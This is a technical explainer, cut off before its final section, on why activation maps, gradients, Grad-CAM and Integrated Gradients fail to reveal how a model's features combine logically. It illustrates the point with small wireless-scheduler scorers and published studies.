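# Feature activations and gradients as raw explanations, and the logical structure they leave out

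## What a raw explanation is

A raw explanation of a machine-learning model is a set of numbers that shows which features of an input influenced the model's output. The numbers may be values from inside the model, derivatives of the output, or scores computed from either. They don't show how the features combined. For instance, they may show that two features mattered, but not whether the output needed both or would have been the same with only one.

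Such explanations belong to explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. People can understand some models directly, by reading off how much each feature adds in a linear model or following the branches of a decision tree to its answer. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, contrast these transparent models with deep neural networks, which people can explain only by analysing the trained model. Raw explanations are one product of that analysis.

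### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns an output f(x). A feature is one input variable, such as the brightness of a pixel or the length of a user's queue.

The network computes its output in small steps, each carried out by a unit, often called a neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves all others unchanged. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0, its total on the inputs 3 and 4 is 2·3 − 4 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. On the inputs 1 and 4, the total is −2, and ReLU returns 0.

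Without a step like ReLU, a network would amount to one weighted sum, however many layers it had. A weighted sum cannot express a condition such as "only if both", but ReLU's bend at zero makes such conditions possible. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples or to earn rewards, so a trained network may contain many conditions that nobody wrote down.

### The terms

An *activation* is the value a unit takes on a given input. The unit above has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and 0 when they are 1 and 4. A variable that the network computes in this way is called a hidden feature.

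A *gradient* is the list of derivatives of a chosen output with respect to each feature, at one input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. Gradients are appealing partly because they take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for every feature, whereas changing the features one at a time takes at least one run of the model per feature. Researchers who work on image classifiers often display the gradient as a *saliency map*, a picture with one score per pixel.

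An *attribution* is a score that credits a feature with part of the output. Zhang and colleagues write φᵢ(x) for the score of feature i on input x, and also use the term for scores given to training examples and to components inside the network. Most attribution methods estimate what the output would have been without a feature by using a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input chosen to suit the task. The baseline might be a black picture for an image, or an empty queue and a poor signal for a phone user waiting for data.

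*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) distinguishes two ideas of importance. Gradients reflect the first, that a feature is important if changing it greatly changes the output. Attributions reflect the second, that the scores of all the features must add up to the output, so each feature's importance is its share. Methods based on different ideas can pick out entirely different features on the same network, so an importance score is hard to interpret without knowing which idea it is based on.

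An *interaction* is the part of a model's response to two or more features that remains after subtracting its responses to each feature alone. For example, if switching on either of two features alone adds nothing to the output, but switching on both adds 1, then the whole 1 is interaction.

*Logical structure is* the way features combine to produce an output. AND requires both features, OR requires at least one, exclusive or (XOR) requires exactly one, and NOT requires a feature to be absent. Unlike an interaction, which is a quantity, logical structure covers every combination of the features, including those not present in the given input.

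### Raw numbers, sentences and rules

"Raw explanation" is not a standard technical term. Xiao and colleagues use "raw" for saliency over single pixels or tokens, and they complain that network operators can do little with it until someone maps it to quantities such as channel quality or interference. A score for "channel quality" resolves this complaint, which is about vocabulary, but the score is still raw in the sense that matters for logical structure, because an operator cannot tell from it whether good channel quality would have been enough by itself.

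Putting the numbers into words does not settle the matter either. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show one credit decision in three forms. The model predicts that an applicant is a good credit risk. The numbers come from SHAP, a widely used attribution method that borrows its formula from cooperative game theory, and a positive number pushes towards "bad risk":

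| Feature | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

Cedro and Martens then present the same content as what they call a description, which states the list in order of size, and as a narrative. In the narrative, the loan amount first pushes the prediction towards bad risk, the applicant's age counters this most strongly, renting reduces the concern further, and together these factors outweigh the amount. They argue that the narrative explains why the prediction occurred, while the list shows only what influenced it.

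The narrative is easier to follow, but it still only describes a sum, in which the numbers add up to −0.09. A reader cannot learn from it whether a 22-year-old who owned a home would have received the same answer, or whether age counted only because the loan was small. A rule would answer such questions. An invented example is "if the loan is under 5,000 euros, and the applicant is either under 25 or renting, predict good risk." This rule is less fluent than the narrative and has no numbers for importance, but it determines the prediction for every combination of the three conditions that satisfies it. A raw explanation therefore differs from a rule in content, whether it is presented as numbers or as prose.

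### Guo's three modes of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, Weisi Guo's 2019 review for sixth-generation mobile networks, was an early attempt to sort explanations for wireless systems. Guo starts from two conditions. The model's prediction should be correct, and it should rest on the correct features and logic, in a way that fits human reasoning and experience. Guo considers the second condition much harder to define. The review then distinguishes three ways an explanation might reach a person.

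*Visualisation with case studies* highlights the parts of the input that led to the output, preferably in cases where an engineer already knows the right answer and can immediately accept or reject the highlighted features. Guo puts gradients in this category. In the review's example, a display shows that the spectral-efficiency reward of two users (roughly, the data rate they get from a given slice of spectrum) has a high impact on a network's choice of action.

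In *hypothesis testing*, an engineer starts with a claim, such as that a certain feature is important or that the output never falls when the signal improves. The engineer then checks the claim against inputs and outputs and accepts or rejects it.

*Didactic statements* describe in natural language which features and which functions of the algorithm produced the decision. Guo considers them perhaps the ultimate form of explanation and the most demanding, because they require a strong understanding of the model and an interface between machine and person.

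Raw explanations fit best under visualisation. They can also supply evidence for a hypothesis about which features matter, but they are much weaker evidence for one about the shape of the function, because that concerns inputs other than the one being explained. The survey *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) adopted hypothesis testing and didactic statements as human-like reasoning modules for radio systems, which suggests that its authors also wanted more than highlighted inputs.

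Guo's scheme sorts explanations by form, which limits its use for the present question. In the review's closing scenario, a network denies service to some users. A user receives a simple statement through an app, and an engineer receives a quantitative analysis from a local linear model, a weighted sum fitted to the network's behaviour near one input. The engineer's version has more detail, but a weighted sum cannot express "only if both". The user's version could lack logical structure too if it only named a feature. The condition that a prediction rest on the correct *logic* is the part of the scheme that comes closest to requiring such structure.

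### What an allocation model does

An allocation model divides a limited resource among competing users or tasks. In a mobile network, the resource is radio capacity, and a part of the base station called the scheduler allocates it. MathWorks, whose software simulates 5G networks, describes the resource block as the smallest unit of frequency that a scheduler allocates. Each block consists of twelve subcarriers, which are narrow neighbouring bands of spectrum. Under the 5G specification, as reproduced in School of Specs' *38.300v19.3.0*, schedulers assign resources by considering how much data is waiting for each device and the quality of service each device requires. They may also consider radio conditions, which the base station measures or the device reports.

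Engineers have long written such schedulers by hand. A round-robin scheduler gives each user a turn. A best-channel scheduler favours whoever has the strongest signal, and a proportional-fair scheduler weighs the rate a user could get now against the rate that user has been getting. Anyone who reads the code can follow the logic of all three.

Learned models replace the written rule with a network. Some learn from examples. Xiao and colleagues cite a network by Sun and colleagues that nearly matches the throughput of a standard iterative algorithm in less computing time. Others learn by reinforcement. The model tries actions, receives rewards, and acquires a policy, which maps observed states to actions. In Guo's example, the state includes interference, load and signal strength, the actions include continuing to serve a user or moving that user to Wi-Fi, and the reward reflects how efficiently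 the wireless network uses spectrum and energy.

Operators want to know more about such decisions than which inputs influenced them. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, by Shuaishuai Guo, Zhong and colleagues, surveys reinforcement-learning models that share capacity among "slices", virtual networks that each serve one kind of traffic. It lists questions an operator might ask about a single decision, including whether queue length or some other indicator was pivotal, and what change in circumstances would have flipped the outcome. The answers to both questions depend on how the inputs combine.

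### Four scorers

A deliberately small allocation model makes the differences easy to check by hand. A scorer decides whether a user gets a resource block. It has two binary features: q is 1 if the user has a long queue of waiting data and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the user has a good channel and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the user gets the block, and a score of 0 means that the user does not. There are four versions:

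- AND = ReLU(q + c − 1)
- OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − q − c)
- SUM = (q + c)/2
- XOR = OR − AND

AND and OR each need one ReLU unit. XOR uses both of those units, and SUM needs none. Their outputs on the four possible users are as follows.

| q (long queue) | c (good channel) | AND | OR | SUM | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
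| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under AND, a user gets the block only if their queue is long and their channel is good. This wastes little spectrum, but a user at the edge of the cell, where the signal is poor, never gets a block, however long their queue grows. Xiao and colleagues say that explanations should expose, for example, a learned scheduler that starves such users.

Under OR, either condition is enough for a user to get a block. The user at the edge of the cell gets served, though each block carries less data over a poor channel. A user with a good channel and almost nothing to send gets a block too.

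SUM gives half a point for each condition that holds, whether or not the other holds, so it is the only one of the four without an interaction. Someone has to set a cut-off before a score of 0.5 can lead to a decision. Blocking users who score above 0.5 gives the same decisions as AND, and blocking those who score above 0 gives the same decisions as OR, but no cut-off on SUM reproduces XOR.

A scheduler that follows XOR serves users who meet exactly one condition and refuses those who meet both. An engineer would be unlikely to choose this rule, since a user who meets both has plenty to send and can send it quickly. Someone debugging a learned scheduler would want to catch this kind of behaviour.

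Suppose a user has a long queue and a good channel, and the operator asks whether the queue was pivotal. AND, OR and SUM all give this user a score of 1. If the queue empties while the channel stays good, the AND score drops to 0, the OR score stays at 1, and the SUM score falls to 0.5. Under XOR, the user doesn't get the block at first, but gets it once the queue empties.

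## Activations: what a unit responds to and whether the output uses it

An activation map displays the activations of one or more units, usually as a heatmap over the input. A bright spot establishes only that a unit responded to that part of the input, but people often also take it as support for the claims that the unit stands for a feature with a name and that the output depended on the unit.

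### One unit in three scorers

Suppose an engineer adds the AND scorer's unit, h = ReLU(q + c − 1), to the OR scorer, so the score becomes OR + w·h. The unit's outgoing weight, w, sets how much its activation adds to the output.

| q | c | Activation of h | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
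| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit's activations don't depend on the weight. With a weight of 0, the scorer is still OR. With a weight of −1, it becomes XOR, and the user who meets both conditions loses the block. With a weight of 1, the score is q + c, which is twice SUM and has no interaction. A unit that responds only when both conditions hold can therefore be part of a scorer that only adds the two conditions. An engineer could describe the unit perfectly, as "long queue and good channel", and still not know which rule the scorer uses to assign the block.

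*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, separating internal activation from evidence sufficiency, which is whether the highlighted evidence would be enough to produce the output.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Most work on activation maps concerns convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with one activation per position. A feature map doesn't show how later layers use it, so researchers weight each map by its effect on the output.

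Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in 2016 for networks that average each final feature map to a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. CAM multiplies each map by the weight of its average and adds up the results. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of those weights. Their method has six steps:

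1. Run the network on an image and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of one layer. This is usually the last convolutional layer, whose units respond to things like parts of objects and still have positions.
2. Choose a class and compute the derivative of its score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the derivatives over the cells of each map. This gives one channel weight αₖ per map.
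4. Multiply each map by its channel weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU to the totals.
6. Stretch the result, which is only 14 × 14 cells in some common networks, to the size of the image.

In symbols, the map before stretching is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). On the kind of network that CAM requires, the two methods give the same picture.

A made-up network with two feature maps of four cells each shows what gets lost. Its class score is a weighted sum of the eight activations, with no bias. The derivative of the score with respect to each activation is therefore that activation's weight, and multiplying the two gives exactly what the activation contributed to the score.

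| Cell | A¹ | Derivative | A² | Derivative | Weighted sum | After ReLU | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The derivatives average 1 for the first map and −1 for the second, so the weighted sum is A¹ − A². Stretched over the picture, the result highlights the entire left side, even though the top-left cell raised the score by 12 and the bottom-left cell lowered it by 4.

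Averaging causes this error because it gives a whole feature map one weight. It replaces the derivatives of 6 and −2 with an average of 1, which loses the sign and size of the effect at each position. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead. In the example, this gives the true contributions in the last column. They proved that HiResCAM gives the true contributions for any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer, meaning one weighted sum per class. Neither method has this guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers.

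The final ReLU discards evidence against the class. In the example, the top-right cell lowered the score by 4 and the bottom-right cell had no effect, but both end up at 0. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only what supports a class, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlight more than the chosen object. This is reasonable for locating a dog, but a poor choice for finding out why a scheduler refused a user. In the three scorers above, multiplying h by its derivative gives 1, 0 and −1 for the user who meets both conditions. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the unit that removed the block looks the same as a unit with no effect.

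### Bright regions that cannot affect the output

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a full-scale example of the zero-weight case. They trained an image classifier with the weights leading out of the lower part of the final feature maps fixed at 0, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The classifier still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the fixed weights.

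They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture showing one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Grad-CAM highlighted the blind strip too, which held about 22% of the heatmap's magnitude (measured as a ratio of Euclidean norms). Six other methods, all of which use a single weight for each whole feature map, also highlighted the strip to varying degrees. Only HiResCAM left the strip dark, but it blanked out 61% of the image, including areas that could affect the output.

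Draelos and Carin's results suggest that observers can't count on spotting such errors by eye. They showed crowd workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for a network on which HiResCAM is provably exact. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, more workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) accordingly measures whether a map covers the object separately from whether it is faithful to the model. If a model relies on the background, a faithful map should miss the object.

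An accurate model does not always produce a sensible map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared two convolutional networks that classify wafer defects with the same balanced accuracy of about 0.90. Their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quadrant of an image, hardly varied with the input, and did not follow the shape of the defect.

### What a unit stands for

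To name a unit, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a language model might respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, so its activation alone is not enough to determine which was present.

One more input could make the scheduler's unit polysemantic. Let e be 1 if the user is making an emergency call and 0 otherwise, and let the unit be ReLU(q + c + 2e − 1). On ordinary traffic, this unit behaves exactly like h, so an engineer who examined only ordinary traffic would name it "long queue and good channel". But it also has an activation of 1 for an emergency caller with a short queue and a poor channel.

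Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that polysemantic units arise because networks represent more features than they have units, spreading each feature over several units so that the features overlap. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations using a larger set of features, each ideally with one meaning. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 such features. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers will struggle to suppress an unwanted concept if the autoencoder never learned it.

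The problem may also be smaller than many researchers thought. In November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire reported that written descriptions of individual units could predict with 95% accuracy when those units would fire. Predicting activations on new inputs is a much better test of a name than showing a set of examples, but it still tests only when the unit responds. For example, the name "long queue and good channel" predicts h perfectly in all three scorers.

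### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to find out whether the output depends on a unit. They set the unit's activation to a reference value, re-run the rest of the network and record how the output changes. This can distinguish cases in which the activation is the same. For the user who meets both conditions, setting h to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 1 if the weight is 1, leaves it at 1 if the weight is 0, and raises it from 0 to 1 if the weight is −1.

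The result holds only for the inputs tested. For the other three users, h is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, whatever the weight. A null result can also mislead when either of two units is enough to produce an output, because removing only one has no effect. Zhang and colleagues note that changing one feature at a time misses joint effects, and the same is true of units. Testing every unit also takes a lot of computation, since each needs its own run of the network.

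The choice of reference value matters too. Researchers often use zero, but a unit in a large network may never be at zero on real inputs, so setting it to zero may harm the output for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by giving the selected units, 0.1% of the total, the activations they would have had on an alternative version of the input. Other researchers use a unit's average activation.

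Individually realistic activation values can form an unrealistic combination. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that swapping individual activations between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural state, for almost any shape the set of natural states might have. They also measured departures from natural states in three widely used intervention methods.

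The small scorer shows how this can lead to a false conclusion. The OR scorer has its own unit, o = ReLU(1 − q − c), which is 1 only for a user who meets neither condition. For real users, o and h are never both 1. If w is 0 and we add the activation of another unit, ReLU(o + h − 1), to the score, the scorer still behaves as OR because this unit is 0 for every real user. But if an experimenter takes the user who meets neither condition and sets h to 1, the extra unit becomes 1 and the score rises from 0 to 1. The experimenter would conclude that h causes blocks, although h doesn't change any real user's score.

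Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious". Other departures from natural states are harmless because later layers cancel them out, and which kind matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. They reduced the departures by training the intervention to stay close to natural states, which they present as a first step. Their objection is a reason to choose reference values carefully, but ablation is still better evidence of a unit's effect than activations are, since an activation carries no information about that effect.

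### A signal classifier that relied on power

Xiao and colleagues warn that a wireless model can look interpretable in its activation maps and still rely too much on signal power. The warning is based on a study by Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025), *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*, which tested a network called ORACLE. ORACLE identifies which of several near-identical radios sent a signal, supposedly from tiny imperfections in the hardware. It was right 99.7% of the time on unaltered signals from six radios.

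Trudeau and Chowdhury used Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients. It masks the input with each feature map, then weights the map by the class score that the network gives the masked input. The resulting maps looked right because they lit up where a Wi-Fi packet began and stayed dark over the weak noise before it. They then replaced part of the signal with random noise at the same power as device 0's signal, and the network identified the noise as device 0. They reported a 99.7% rate for this error. Retraining the network with an extra class for pure noise cut the rate to less than 1%.

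When the noise had the same average power as the signal, the map highlighted the noise even though the network did not classify it as the device. This clue led Trudeau and Chowdhury to suspect that the network relied on power, and they confirmed it by changing the input. The map alone could not have confirmed this, because it only showed *when* the important part of the signal occurred. A packet's power and its traces of hardware imperfections occur at the same moments, so a network that relies on either can produce the same map. The fault was specific to ORACLE. A second network, T-Prime, which classifies types of Wi-Fi signal, assigned noise to the same class whatever its power, perhaps because that class most resembles noise.

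Activation maps are better at revealing a wrong feature when it occupies its own part of the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained to associate a white square in the corner with cars. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on that corner in 100% of images with the square and 92% of images without it. The 92% figure helps catch the fault, but it also means that the map often highlighted the corner when no square was there. The test was also easier than most because its designer knew where to look. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cautions that an explanation of a single image may not reveal a shortcut even when the model uses it consistently.

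When researchers don't know of a shortcut the network might be using, they can still check whether the highlighted region matters. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) ran this check on a network that classifies shots in video clips. Blurring the highlighted regions reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points more than blurring random ones, which is good evidence that the network used something in those regions. But in three-fifths of the three-point shots, the maps highlighted the courtside crowd as well as the shooter, and the study could not rule out that the network partly relied on broadcast features.

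## Gradients: sensitivity at a point and contribution to a result

Finding out what the output responds to takes far less computation with gradients than with ablation. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and people who want an explanation usually want to know how much of the output each feature accounts for. Most of the methods below try to use gradients to estimate that amount.

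### The saliency map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. It starts from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values and the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image I₀, and the weights w of that function are the gradient of S at I₀. The paper's saliency map shows the size of the gradient, |wᵢ|, at each pixel. For a colour pixel, which has red, green and blue values, the map uses the largest of the three sizes.

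Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. The OR scorer, 1 − ReLU(1 − q − c), is small enough to do by hand. To take derivatives, let q and c have values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a half-full queue. A forward pass computes the total z = 1 − q − c, then the activation o = ReLU(z), then the score 1 − o. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse and multiplies their derivatives:

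1. The score falls by 1 when o rises by 1, so the first factor is −1.
2. ReLU passes on a small change if z is above 0 and blocks it if z is below 0, so the second factor is 1 or 0.
3. The total z falls by 1 when q or c rises by 1, so the third factor is −1 for each feature.

For the user who meets neither condition, z is 1 and the derivative is (−1)·1·(−1) = 1 for both features. The first two factors are the same for q and c, so the software computes them once. In large networks, it reuses most of the computation this way, so a single backward pass can give the derivatives for thousands of pixels. If a unit feeds several later units, the pass adds up the products along all the routes. ReLU has no derivative at z = 0, where its graph bends, and software usually uses 0 there.

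Saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses allowed per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but it had been trained on object locations.

### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two ideas of importance with a linear model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment adds far more to the predicted capital than one in the first. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000,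 of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second.

The gradient gives the *sensitivity* of the output to each feature, and the dollar amounts give each feature's *contribution*. Sensitivity is useful to someone deciding what to change. For example, an attacker can use it to find the smallest change that makes a classifier fail. Contribution is more useful for explaining a past result, but it requires a baseline, which in the investment example is investing nothing.

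The saliency map also drops the sign of the gradient, so it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

### Saturation

The OR scorer shows how much sensitivity and contribution can differ. For the user with a long queue and a good channel, z is −1, so ReLU blocks small changes in the inputs and the gradient is (0, 0), even though the score is 1. The gradient is correct, since a slightly shorter queue or slightly worse channel would not change this user's score. But anyone who read it as a measure of importance would conclude that neither the queue nor the channel helped the user get the block.

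This flattening is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje illustrate it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) with a network that computes the same function as the OR scorer. They point out that removing one feature at a time also fails here, as it does for redundant units.

Saturation is common in large networks too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs, gradually brightened each one from black to its normal level, and recorded the score that an image classifier gave its top class. The score levelled off for all thirty, for most of them by about 20% of normal brightness. The activations in the middle layers levelled off as well, so the final step that turns scores into probabilities could not be the only cause. They hypothesize that the gradients of important features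 are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well.

They found the same problem in a language model, which gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The word "more" made "than" likely, but its gradient was −0.0009, which is tiny and has the wrong sign.

Another test used a photograph that the classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is good evidence that the areas contributed little to the score. The gradient could still be correct, because it only describes the effect of small changes, and blacking out an area is a large one.

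### Gradient times input

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Gradient times input* was originally a way to sharpen saliency maps. *Not Just a Black Box* also interprets it as an estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero. The estimate assumes the function is a straight line from the feature's current value to zero. It is exact for the two investments, giving $105,000 and $10,000.

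For a network with bends, the estimate can be far off. At (1, 1), OR still gets (0, 0), because its gradient is zero and multiplying by the input doesn't change that. AND gets (1, 1), which adds up to 2 although the score is 1, because the method leaves out the bias of −1.

Scores can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). When x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the score for x rises from 0 to 10.1.

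A feature whose value is 0 always gets a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it perfectly. Similarly, if a scheduler refuses a user because the queue is empty, the queue length scores 0 even though it is the reason for the decision.

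### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at gradients between a baseline and the input, in addition to the gradient at the input itself. Their method, *Integrated Gradients*, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each feature's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

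IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far.

The attributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). To see why, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left-hand side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side gives the sum of the attributions, so the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). The argument still holds for a ReLU network if the line only crosses the network's bends, but if the line runs along a bend, the derivatives to be averaged are not well defined there.

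For OR, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α).

| Part of the line | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1/2 | 2α | (1, 1) |
| α above 1/2 | 1 | (0, 0) |

Each derivative is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so it averages 1/2. Both features change by 1, so each gets 1/2, and the two add up to the full score of 1. AND and SUM produce the same two numbers from this baseline, so completeness is not enough to tell which rule the scorer follows.

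Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is wrong. With 20 points on the OR line, only nine have α below 1/2, so each feature gets 0.45 and the check would find a total of 0.9 instead of 1.

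Integrated Gradients gave more sensible results on the language model, where it gave "more" an attribution of 0.66 for the prediction of "than". In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared it with plain gradients on 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated Gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box for 82 photographs, but the researchers cautioned that a network may also rely on the background.

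They had a more practical success with a network that predicts whether molecules will bind to a target. Several carbon atoms in one molecule got exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. The attributions didn't explain the fault, but the repeated value prompted the researchers to investigate, and they found that the network had only one convolutional layer, too few to distinguish those atoms.

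Averaging along the line can introduce errors. The flat half contributes exactly zero in the OR scorer, but in a large network the gradients there are small rather than zero, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows that they are of poor quality. In one of its examples, the gradient 2% of the way along the line explained the decision very well on its own. It therefore proposes concentrating on the part of the line where the output changes quickly.

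### The choice of baseline

Baselines other than (0, 0) give different attributions for the same user at (1, 1), even though the scorer is still OR.

| Baseline | OR score at baseline | Attribution of q | Attribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty queue, poor channel: (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half-full queue, poor channel: (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full queue, poor channel: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
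| Mean of the four possible users: (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the four users in turn, results averaged | 0.75 on average | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every row satisfies completeness. In the second row, for example, the score rises by 0.5 and the attributions add up to 0.5. The third row is all zeros because a user with a full queue already gets the block under OR, so there is no rise in score to attribute. The fourth row is also all zeros, because the average user has half a queue and half a good channel, which together are enough for the full score, although such a user might not exist.

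Researchers use several kinds of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and references specific to the type of input, such as a blurred image. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report their baseline with their results.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. A black baseline still leaves the black ball with no attribution, because the formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, which is zero there. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first deciding what to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they shuffled the letters of each sequence several times and averaged the results, which compares a sequence with others of the same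 composition.

This advice suits allocation models well. If an operator wants to know why one user got a block and another did not, the second user is the natural baseline. An all-zeros baseline is a common default, but it compares the first user with an idle user who has a poor signal, and the operator may not care about that comparison.

The route from baseline to input is also a choice. A route from (0, 0) that first fills the queue and then improves the channel attributes the whole 1 to q and nothing to c. The opposite order reverses this, and both results are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single route that always gives interchangeable features equal attributions when their values are equal.

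### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

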